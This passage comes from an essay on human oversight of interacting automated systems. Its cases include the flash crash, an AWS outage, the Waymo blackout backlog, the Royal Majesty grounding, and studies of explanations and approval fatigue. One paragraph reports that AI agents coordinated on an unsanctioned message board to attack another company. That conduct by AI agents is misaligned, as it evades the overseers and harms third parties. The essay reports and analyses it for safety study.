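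CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, but it also pointed out in its testimony that the stock market, which had no such pause, kept falling steeply after the E-mini stopped. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level at 2:40. The two markets differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that stopping one part of a chain may leave the rest in trouble. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the exchange's newer safeguard, which also pauses related options and keeps them paused for a few seconds after the futures reopen.

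The role of high-frequency traders is more disputed. Euromoney reported that some people in the industry doubted the official explanation. An earlier version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. The published version finds that they didn't change how they traded when prices fell. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's 75,000. If this is right, their programs traded as they had on the three previous days, but this no longer worked in that day's market.

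People had made important choices beforehand. A speech on the CFTC's website, *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, notes that the fund and its broker chose a program over human traders, apparently gave it the whole order at once, and set no limit on price or time. A price limit could have interrupted the loop even if no one had predicted how the other programs would respond.

US exchanges also have rules for halting the whole market after a steep fall. They halted it four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021).

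### An empty address record

Five seconds were enough to steady the E-mini market, but a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, lasted more than 14 hours in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how a conflict between two automated processes led to it.

Computers find online services through the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts a name into numerical addresses. The DNS records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, must change constantly as servers are added and removed. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new list of addresses, and another called the Enactor applies it. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that the work can continue if one fails.

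Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in use. It then updates the service's addresses one by one, which is usually quick. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor had unusually long delays. The table shows what happened to the main address record for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Address record |
|---|---|---|---|
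| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer than the one in use | Not yet involved | Earlier plan |
| 2 | Keeps retrying other updates | Applies a much newer plan | Newest plan |
| 3 | Applies its own plan, now old | Starts deleting old plans | Old plan |
| 4 | Has finished this update | Deletes the old plan | Empty |

The first Enactor's check was correct when it ran, but it was out of date by the third step. Checking again at the moment of writing would have prevented the mistake. Deleting old plans was also sensible, as long as none was in use. The empty record then left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan, so people had to repair it.

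AWS calls the problem a latent defect, so one can question whether every machine worked. Each Enactor followed its instructions, and the defect lay in an instruction written on the assumption that the work would finish quickly. Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety applies here, because the Enactors were reliable but the system they formed was not safe. The case also supports Perrow's warning about backups. With only one Enactor, none could have overtaken another, although the service would then have depended on that one program.

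Engineers found the source of the trouble within 50 minutes and restored all the address records by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the outage began. Disruption continued until 2:20 that afternoon because other automated systems had fallen behind or were acting on bad information.

One of these systems managed the physical servers that AWS rents out. Before it could start new work on a server, it needed a current lease, which is a regularly renewed record that the system controls that server. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the system tried to renew them all at once. Suppose it could process 1,000 renewals a minute and each request expired after five minutes. It could clear a queue of 4,000, but in a queue of 40,000 most requests would expire before their turn and go back to the end of the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers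 eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, and the system had renewed every lease by 5:28 a.m.

New servers then came into service before their network settings had fully reached them, so automatic health checks failed even for working equipment. The system removed that equipment from service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching added load to the checking system, which slowed down and triggered further removals. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off automatic removal, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

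Even the website for reporting problems failed because of bad information. AWS had designed it to bypass an account-checking system if that system didn't respond. But the system responded with invalid answers, so the website didn't bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much equipment could be removed when health checks failed. The limit is a sensible precaution because engineers don't have to predict why the checks might be wrong.

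### Interactions among AI agents

The programs in both cases followed fairly narrow rules, while AI agents can choose their own steps towards a goal. Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of advanced agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. They also list seven conditions that can lead to these failures: private information, network effects, the pressures that shape which agents people build and use, unstable dynamics, problems of trust, abilities or goals that appear only in a group, and weak security. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, finds that tests of single agents can't predict the hazards that arise among several.

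Agents may also interact when their developers believe they can't. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents from the AI company OpenAI had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and coordinated an attack on another company. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the board. This undermines the assumption of independence behind the reliability sum, although it wasn't strictly an interaction failure, since nobody had designed the agents to behave that way. If agents can share what they learn, 1,200 test runs in separate environments provide much less evidence than 1,200 independent runs would.

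### When the machines can hurt someone

Neither the crash nor the outage involved a machine that could run somebody over, but the same mechanisms can occur on farms, on roads and in operating theatres, because they depend on timing and on the information each machine has about the others. These two cases are well known because they were spectacular and left detailed records, so they can't be used to estimate how often balers or drug pumps fail this way.

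Physical machines usually give people more time to react. In the half second that the E-mini took to fall, a tractor moving at 8 km/h travels about 1.1 metres, and a patient's depth of anaesthesia changes very little. The harm they cause, however, is harder to undo. An exchange can cancel trades made at absurd prices, and AWS could restore its address records, but a crushed hand may never fully recover.

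Pausing is also more complicated, because machines differ in how they can safely stop. A market can pause for five seconds without hurting anyone, but a car at 100 km/h covers about 139 metres in that time. A grain cart can usually stop where it is, while a ventilator must restart soon. Each machine needs a fallback that suits its job, and the fallbacks must also be safe together.

The exchange and AWS each controlled the system in which the programs interacted, so they could stop all the programs and examine their own records afterwards. In many physical chains, no company has that control. A farmer with a tractor and a baler from different makers can at least switch both off, but when three companies' robotaxis block a street in Austin, none of the companies can stop the others' cars.

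## Can a distant supervisor step in in time?

When a robotaxi can't determine how to proceed, it can send a request to a person in a control room, who may be on another continent. The request has to reach someone who is free, and that person has to understand the scene before giving advice. The car can wait for this if it is parked at the kerb, but not if it is blocking an ambulance. Researchers studied this problem long before robotaxis, in people who supervised automated factories.

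### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they know how to and leave the operator with the rest, including rare emergencies. The operator then must handle the hardest cases with less practice than before. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

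An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting in a few actions, and the output settles smoothly. A beginner overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only watching may control the process like a beginner, and usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong.

Operators also need to understand what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over so they could work this out. Someone who has to act at once has no time for this and must decide with very little information.

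Watching for trouble is a poor way to stay prepared. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

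Even an attentive operator may be unable to check much. If a company installs a computer because it can process more information than a person, and faster, the operator can't check each decision as it happens. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, and in a chain of machines, one may compensate for a fault in another. For example, if a baler's pick-up gradually clogs, less hay gets through and the tractor speeds up to keep the flake count right. The driver sees normal bales until the pick-up blocks completely.

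Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. The paper draws on existing studies and examples, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how large they are.

### Getting back into the loop

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument with a navigation task. People worked with an expert system, a program that automates decisions in a specialised field, until it failed. Those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much control people had kept also made a difference. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working things out to passively taking them in. If so, a person who still makes some of the decisions should recover faster than one who only watches, but can't look after as many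 machines.

Researchers can use driving simulators to time a takeover, the moment when a person resumes direct control. In one test, drivers received a warning either five or seven seconds before their automated car reached an obstacle. They could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases. With only five seconds, more of them braked and they had less time to check their blind spots. With seven, they spent some of the extra time deciding what to do, so drivers evidently need longer to make a good decision than to get their hands back on the wheel.

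Two other simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 people, compared four levels of automation, starting with manual driving. An event required the driver to act about once every three minutes. Drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react when the automation failed. Real supervision is probably harder, because a driver who has to act every three minutes has little time to lose concentration.

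Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest people take. If takeovers average three seconds but one in twenty takes ten, a seven-second warning would be too short for those slow takeovers, even though it is more than twice the average.

A robotaxi's remote worker starts out knowing less about the situation on the road than any of these drivers. Waymo's remote staff don't watch particular cars. They answer one car's request and then return to a shared pool, so they see an unfamiliar street each time. But they have much less to do than a driver taking over, because they only answer a limited question while the car keeps control of its own movement.

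A remote worker who answers quickly can still be wrong. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and all seven assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the car's own check can miss a mistake.

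### Approving what AI agents do

People who oversee AI agents face a similar difficulty. Many agents ask their user to approve certain steps, which formally puts the user in the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the user meets a harmful one about every five working days, after approving roughly 1,000 others.

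A user can't realistically read everything an agent produces, because it generates plans, reasoning and calls to other programs faster than the user can review them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, so users have little reason to abandon them until one fails.

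The paper's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI systems weakens the judgement needed to check them. It also warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. It is a position paper and relies partly on users' own reports and early studies. It makes a good case that clicking "approve" is a weak safeguard, but doesn't establish how quickly people's skills decline or how many harmful actions they let through.

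### How many machines can one person help?

Engineers call the number of machines that one person can look after the fan-out. The simplest estimate is:

machines per person = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time it takes to help it) + 1

If a machine can work alone for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after 20 such machines. The person helps each machine in turn while the other 19 work alone, and returns to the first when it needs help again.

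This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the machines' requests never overlap and that the person never rests. If requests come at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about three minutes with 20 machines and about 40 seconds with ten. A company that wants quick answers therefore has to pay for staff who are often idle.

If 20 machines request help from one operator at once, and each request takes a minute, the last machine waits 19 minutes. Adding operators and machines in the same proportion doesn't shorten this wait, because ten operators with 200 machines still have 20 requests each. A large shared team does cope better with random requests, since a free operator can take the next one while colleagues are busy. But no operator is free to do this when a common cause makes every machine request help at the same time.

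Whether a long wait is dangerous depends on where the machine waits. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks should stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. A car that waits in the middle of a junction may be safe for its passenger but still block everyone else.

### The San Francisco blackout

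On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion.

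Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, in a category meant for cars that can't proceed without outside help. Some cars must have stopped more than once, since a company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the area. Some news coverage wrongly reported more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that not all the stops happened at dark signals,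 since congestion and erratic drivers also stopped cars.

A queue like this can grow even if the staff are only slightly too slow. Suppose 100 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 90. After 55 minutes, 550 cars are waiting, and a new request will take about six minutes to reach the front. This can happen without anything breaking, and the delay is hardly noticeable for the first few minutes.

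*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One caller spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. A second Waymo blocked a fire crew, and a third delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

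The second queue made the first one worse, an effect the formula leaves out. The dispatchers knew which cars were in front of an ambulance or a fire engine, but they had to wait a long time on the hotline before they could tell Waymo. From July 2026, a California law requires companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA warns that its staff didn't keep these records to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but the cars already out still had to get off the streets.

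### Cars that blocked other cars

According to Waymo, the cars' requests to remote staff arrived during the blackout, but the answers came too slowly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the cars off from those staff. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

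Waymo acknowledges that it wrote the confirmation rule out of caution in its early days and had to adapt it to a larger fleet. A few dozen cars can ask a person for confirmation with little trouble, but when hundreds are caught in the same blackout, the streets can fill with waiting cars, even though each one is doing what its designers intended.

The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis in images from that evening were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Suppose car A asks for help first, but car B, which asked later, is blocking it. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they tell A to go when it can't move. A may then need to ask again by the time B has cleared the junction, which adds a request to the queue without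 speeding up either car.

Smith also speculated that companies may have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. A rough calculation gives the idea some support. Suppose all 829 cars had asked at once, 70 remote workers had been free, and each answer had taken 30 seconds. Each worker would have handled about 12 requests, and the last car would have waited less than six minutes. This calculation leaves out that cars could ask again at the next dark signal, that the staff also served other cities, and that answers may have taken longer than usual. Still, staff numbers may not explain the whole delay, and Waymo hasn't published how long the cars waited.

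Waymo has since changed its software and procedures. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so that they can act sooner. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that at a city hearing in March 2026 the company described a triage system for operational problems. The regional marking is probably the most useful of these changes because it prevents a queue from forming, while triage helps once there is one.

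### Forty-three cars for each remote worker

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per person, counting cars that are parked or charging. The ratio for cars on the road is lower, and company representatives declined to give it at the March hearing.

Under the fan-out formula, if helping a car takes 30 seconds, one person can look after 43 cars only if each goes at least 21 minutes between requests. Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds, so the ratio is plausible for an ordinary day. Outsiders can't check it because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles need help.

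The number may also be out of date. In February Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week in six cities. By September it was providing about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo may have hired more staff since February, or the same number of staff may be covering many more trips.

About half of the staff work in the Philippines, which drew sharp questions at the hearing. A message typically takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and a worker abroad, compared with 150 milliseconds for a worker in the United States. Markey's office treats the difference as a safety risk. The extra tenth of a second would matter a great deal if staff steered the cars, but it is trivial compared with a queue that lasts minutes. A Waymo manager told the hearing that staff location had played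 no part in the December trouble, and this seems right.

The size of the reserve matters more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) quotes the same manager as saying the company can increase the supply of remote staff to meet demand, but a colleague couldn't say how many extra people the company had hired for surges. Reserve staff also have to be available quickly. In December, the service was suspended less than an hour after requests rose.

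### Would better machines solve the problem?

Companies reply that their machines request help less often as they improve. In its letter to Markey, Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen materially, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of them before a remote worker answers. This is a strong reply under ordinary conditions, because fewer requests mean shorter queues, and a car that resolves its own request doesn't have to wait for a worker.

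When machines need help less often, the longest wait in a surge depends on how many staff the company keeps. Suppose an improvement lets each machine work alone for 199 minutes instead of 19. The formula now allows 200 machines per person. If the company staffs to that limit and every machine needs help at once, the last one waits 199 minutes, about ten times as long as before. If it keeps one person for every 20 machines, the longest wait is still 19 minutes. Waymo expects requests to keep falling and its staffing to "change accordingly". That makes sense for the average load but could leave fewer people to handle a surge.

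Engineers can directly reduce a surge in requests when they know its cause, and the new blackout marking should do this for power cuts. Software improvements are less certain to help with a cause, or a combination of causes, that the software doesn't recognise. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block roads and bring down the mobile network at the same time. The cars would then need more help and might be unable to request it.

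Fewer requests also mean less practice, as Bainbridge predicted. If the cars handle ordinary dark traffic lights alone, a remote worker may seldom see one until hundreds of cars send requests about them in the same hour. Waymo's staff need fewer skills than Bainbridge's operators because they don't take over the driving, and the company retrains them every six months. But they still have to judge an unfamiliar street from camera images within seconds, and more of the cases that reach them will be ones the car couldn't resolve.

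Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. Cummings also wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. San Francisco has asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and for joint exercises to test them.

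Exercises would address both the queue and the lack of practice. Bainbridge cautioned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't imagined, but it is now easy to imagine several hundred cars requesting help at once. A company could rehearse this without putting a car on the street, by sending simulated requests to its staff and timing how long the last request waits.

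## What do people need to understand about a chain?

A robotaxi that sends a request to a control room at least alerts somebody to a problem. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* noticed no such warning, and sailed off course for more than a day. The ship was travelling from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the evening of 10 June 1995. It was about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the error to a cable that had come apart on the roof of the bridge (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997).

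### How the ship lost its position

A satellite receiver sent the ship's position to an autopilot, which steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the receiver's antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its speed, its heading and its last known position. The estimates did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west.

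The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second, showing two abbreviations on its small screen and marking its data as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to check that mark. Its designers expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields or repeat the same position. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that any machine using the data would check the mark. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for such a receiver to report dead reckoning, which helps explain the mismatch. The NTSB still concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to check the mark, because the company claimed the autopilot was compatible with the standard.

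| Equipment | Information it had | What it passed on | What the officers could see or hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Speed and heading, but no satellite signal | Estimated positions, marked invalid | A one-second chirp, then "SOL" and "DR" in small letters in the chart room |
| Autopilot | The receiver's estimates and its own | Steering commands and a position for the map | A map with the ship on its track |
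| Loran-C, a radio navigation receiver | Signals from stations on land | Positions that the autopilot was not set to use | A separate position, if they looked |
| Depth sounder | Depth of water under the ship | Depth, shown at the press of a button | No alarm, because it was set to zero metres |

As a safeguard, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This check was useful while the receiver was receiving satellite signals. Once the cable failed, both estimates came from the same speed and heading sensors, so they agreed and were equally wrong. The alarm never sounded, although the ship was 200 metres off its track within about 13 minutes if the drift was steady.

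The officers' own check had the same weakness. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but took the position from the satellite receiver, so the chart always matched the map. When the chief officer expected to pass a buoy, the radar showed an object where he expected it, but this was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the expected one.

On the next watch, lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights to the second officer, who did nothing. The officer never found the next buoy but told the captain it had been found, partly because the receiver showed the ship on track. A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, and the officer again did nothing. The officer's false report to the captain is hard to excuse, but the NTSB also blamed the equipment's design and the cruise line's training.

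### What a supervisor must be able to find out

A supervisor needs to know which machine is in command, how good its inputs are, what it will do next and what happens if a link is lost. The ship's officers knew that the autopilot was steering, but not that it was using estimated positions, so they expected it to keep to deep water even though it was heading for the shoals. They had seen the abbreviations on the receiver before and understood them, but they probably didn't know that losing the satellite signal could keep the autopilot's alarm from sounding.

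The driver of a tractor and baler needs the same kinds of information. The driver needs to know whether the baler or the driver is setting the speed, whether the flake sensor is clean, and whether the tractor will speed up when the hay thins out. The driver also needs to know whether the tractor will hold its last speed, slow down or return control to the driver if the cable comes loose. A screen that shows only the current speed doesn't provide any of this information.

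### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Many machines have several modes, and the same command or reading can mean different things in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as though a machine is in one mode when it is in another. It can lead to an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its supervisor didn't expect or fails to do something they expected.

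Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had considerable experience with the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. The aircraft's flight management system can follow a planned route by itself and offers at least five ways to change altitude. It can also change mode without a command, for example when the plane reaches a target altitude.

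Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. At that speed, pulling the levers back isn't enough, because the automatic throttle will push them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. Of the four who included it, one didn't know why it was necessary. Later in the flight, the simulator cut off the radio signal that guides a plane down to the runway. The related symbols vanished from the display, but some pilots looking straight at the display took several minutes to notice.

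The researchers chose unusual situations to expose gaps in knowledge, so the results don't measure how often pilots are confused on ordinary flights. But they show that a long run of ordinary flights is a poor test of understanding, because pilots could manage routine work with a few familiar methods and rarely met the cases they didn't understand. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods report similar findings among doctors who used computerised devices in operating theatres.

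Modes are harder to follow in a chain because each machine has its own. If a tractor has five modes and a baler has four, the pair has 20 combinations. A third machine with five modes would raise this to 100. On the *Royal Majesty*, the receiver changed mode by itself while the autopilot stayed in its old one, and the main console did not show this combination.

### Who needs which information?

A supervisor may have only seconds to act, so the information has to be brief and hard to miss. The ship's crew would probably have needed only a message on the main console that the position was an estimate, with an alarm that continued until somebody silenced it.

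That message would not have led a technician to check for a loose cable on the roof. A repairer needs to find the part responsible, which may be in a different machine from the one behaving oddly. *HEXAR* (2026) describes software that selects the relevant component before explaining a robot's behaviour. For example, a robot may ignore its navigation software because it is plugged into its charger, which overrides that software. In test cases with known causes, the system selected the right component for 179 of 180 explanations.

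Repairing a group of AI agents presents a similar problem. *DiLLS* (2026) describes a tool that summarises their behaviour in three layers, from broad activities down to single operations. Four of its 12 users said it helped them notice kinds of failure they had overlooked, such as a system starting one action before finishing the last. The study is small and relies on users' own reports, but the layers suit repair work because a technician needs to open the details only where something looks wrong.

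A farm worker near a driverless sprayer has little use for either kind of detail. They need to know whether the machine is about to move, whether it has detected them and how to stop it, without logging in or reading a manual. Bystanders may also have information that the supervisor lacks. Nearly two hours before the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, people on a fishing boat saw a cruise ship where large ships rarely went and called it by radio. The call didn't sound urgent, the fishermen spoke Portuguese to one another on the same channel, and the ship did not change course.

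Investigators need a record of what each machine sent and received, and when. An event recorder keeps such a record. The ship's bell log, which automatically recorded engine settings, course and speed, was a partial substitute. Its course readings came from the satellite receiver, and from 1:11 p.m. on the first day they alternated between 197 and 0 degrees, although the ship was steering about 336. This allowed the investigators to work out almost exactly when the receiver had lost its satellites. The log was on the bridge throughout the voyage, but an officer had little reason to check it for a navigation fault.

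A regulator has to judge whole combinations of machines, including what they do when a part fails. At a 1996 NTSB forum, makers of ships' bridge systems worried about keeping a system sound as owners added or replaced parts. They wanted an independent authority to check. Regulators also need data on harm, which California lacked for driverless tractors.

Giving everyone all the information would not meet these needs. A complete log of messages is valuable to an investigator, but an officer on watch would struggle to find the one line they have to see.

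### Do explanations make people better overseers?

The explanations that AI systems give with their outputs can raise a person's accuracy without helping them catch the AI's mistakes, as many researchers hope they will. Suppose a person working alone is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI is right 75 per cent. If the explanations persuade the person to follow the AI every time, their accuracy rises to 75 per cent, but they no longer catch any of its mistakes.

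Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a milder version of this effect. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations improved people's accuracy by making them follow the advice more often, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants could also see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. They followed the advice more when the two sources agreed, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the sources agreed. Seeing the sources disagree made no difference to people's decisions.

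Agreement is usually good evidence when the sources are independent, so the participants' reaction was understandable. Agreement becomes dangerous when the sources share a fault, as the ship's receiver and autopilot did for 33 hours. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar effect in teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. When a team's first answer was right, the AI systems misled it in only 1.7 per cent of cases, but this rose to more than 10 per cent when the systems agreed on a wrong answer.

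Other experiments also suggest that assistance makes people trust an AI more without making them better at telling when it is wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the AI was right but did not rise significantly where it was wrong.

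Showing people the evidence may work better than showing them the AI's reasoning. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to fact-check AI-written sentences with help from an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the assistant was right and no worse where it was wrong.

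The team then used the assistant's verdict where its confidence was high and left the rest to people who could see the evidence. This combination was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for the assistant alone. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

Explanations help with some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations from a language model gave the best results in logical reasoning, but were not significantly better than other kinds of extra support in visual reasoning. One likely reason is that people can check an argument step by step, but can't do the same with a program's reasons for interpreting an image a certain way. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) also cites an experiment in which causal explanations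 helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable.

The explanation itself may be wrong. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a language model that produced well-formed but false accounts of another program's behaviour. The researchers did not test whether operators would believe these accounts. Operators might, since Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

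Pricing cars and checking sentences are very different from supervising moving machines under time pressure, so these results may not fully apply there. But an explanation could have done harm on the *Royal Majesty*. A message that the autopilot was steering 336 degrees to stay on the programmed track would have described its behaviour accurately and reassured the officers, but they needed to know where the position data came from.

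### Can a good record replace understanding?

Some systems, such as large AI models, have so many internal connections that even the people who built them can't fully trace how an input leads to an output. One response is to keep such systems out of dangerous work until somebody can explain them. Another is to judge them by their results, as doctors did with aspirin, which they prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

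Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, take a position between these two. Writing mainly about the military, they argue that a skilled user can get to know an opaque system much as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning its habits and the signs that it is near its limits. But they don't think a good record is enough, and their default is not to use an opaque system. They would forbid its use by anyone who lacks a minimum understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make, and they recommend strict limits on where and when others use it.

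They argue for exceptions because people have a limited capacity for judgement. A commander who is about to face more decisions than anyone could handle well might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles and save their own judgement for the other decisions. The argument is reasonable for a narrow task, provided the commander sets the limits before becoming overloaded.

The *Royal Majesty* shows how familiarity can mislead. The officers had seen the satellite receiver fail before, usually for a few minutes. Those failures made the position jump about, which usually set off the autopilot's alarm, so the officers could reasonably conclude that the alarm would warn them of a bad position. That matched their experience until the position drifted smoothly instead of jumping. The NTSB suggests that years of reliable service may also have led them to think they didn't need a second source.

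Wood and Rebera expect users to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, and treat this largely as a matter of character, including honesty and courage. But some of the gaps in the simulator pilots' knowledge probably came from displays that gave them too little feedback, and even honest pilots can't admit to gaps that have never shown up in their flying.

A record also applies to a particular version of a machine. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. In a chain, an update to one machine can change what the whole chain does. Even if a tractor and a baler have each worked well for ten years, that is weak evidence about how they will work together on their first day. A record is much stronger evidence if it covers the same machines and software in similar conditions, and includes failures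 as well as ordinary days. Before anyone depends on a new chain, its owners can gather some of that evidence by unplugging cables and blocking sensors to see what the machines do.

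## When should people give way to the machine?

If an airliner's collision-avoidance system orders a climb and an air traffic controller tells the pilots to descend, the pilots must climb. Few other supervisors of machines have such a rule. The pilots' rule became fully explicit only after a collision in 2002, in which one crew followed the system and the other followed the controller.

The machine is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, calls this kind of equipment ACAS.

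### How two aircraft agree on a manoeuvre

TCAS works separately from the controllers on the ground. It sends out radio queries, and equipment on nearby aircraft replies automatically with their altitude. The delay in each reply shows how far away the other aircraft is. TCAS can then estimate how soon the two will meet:

time left = distance ÷ closing speed

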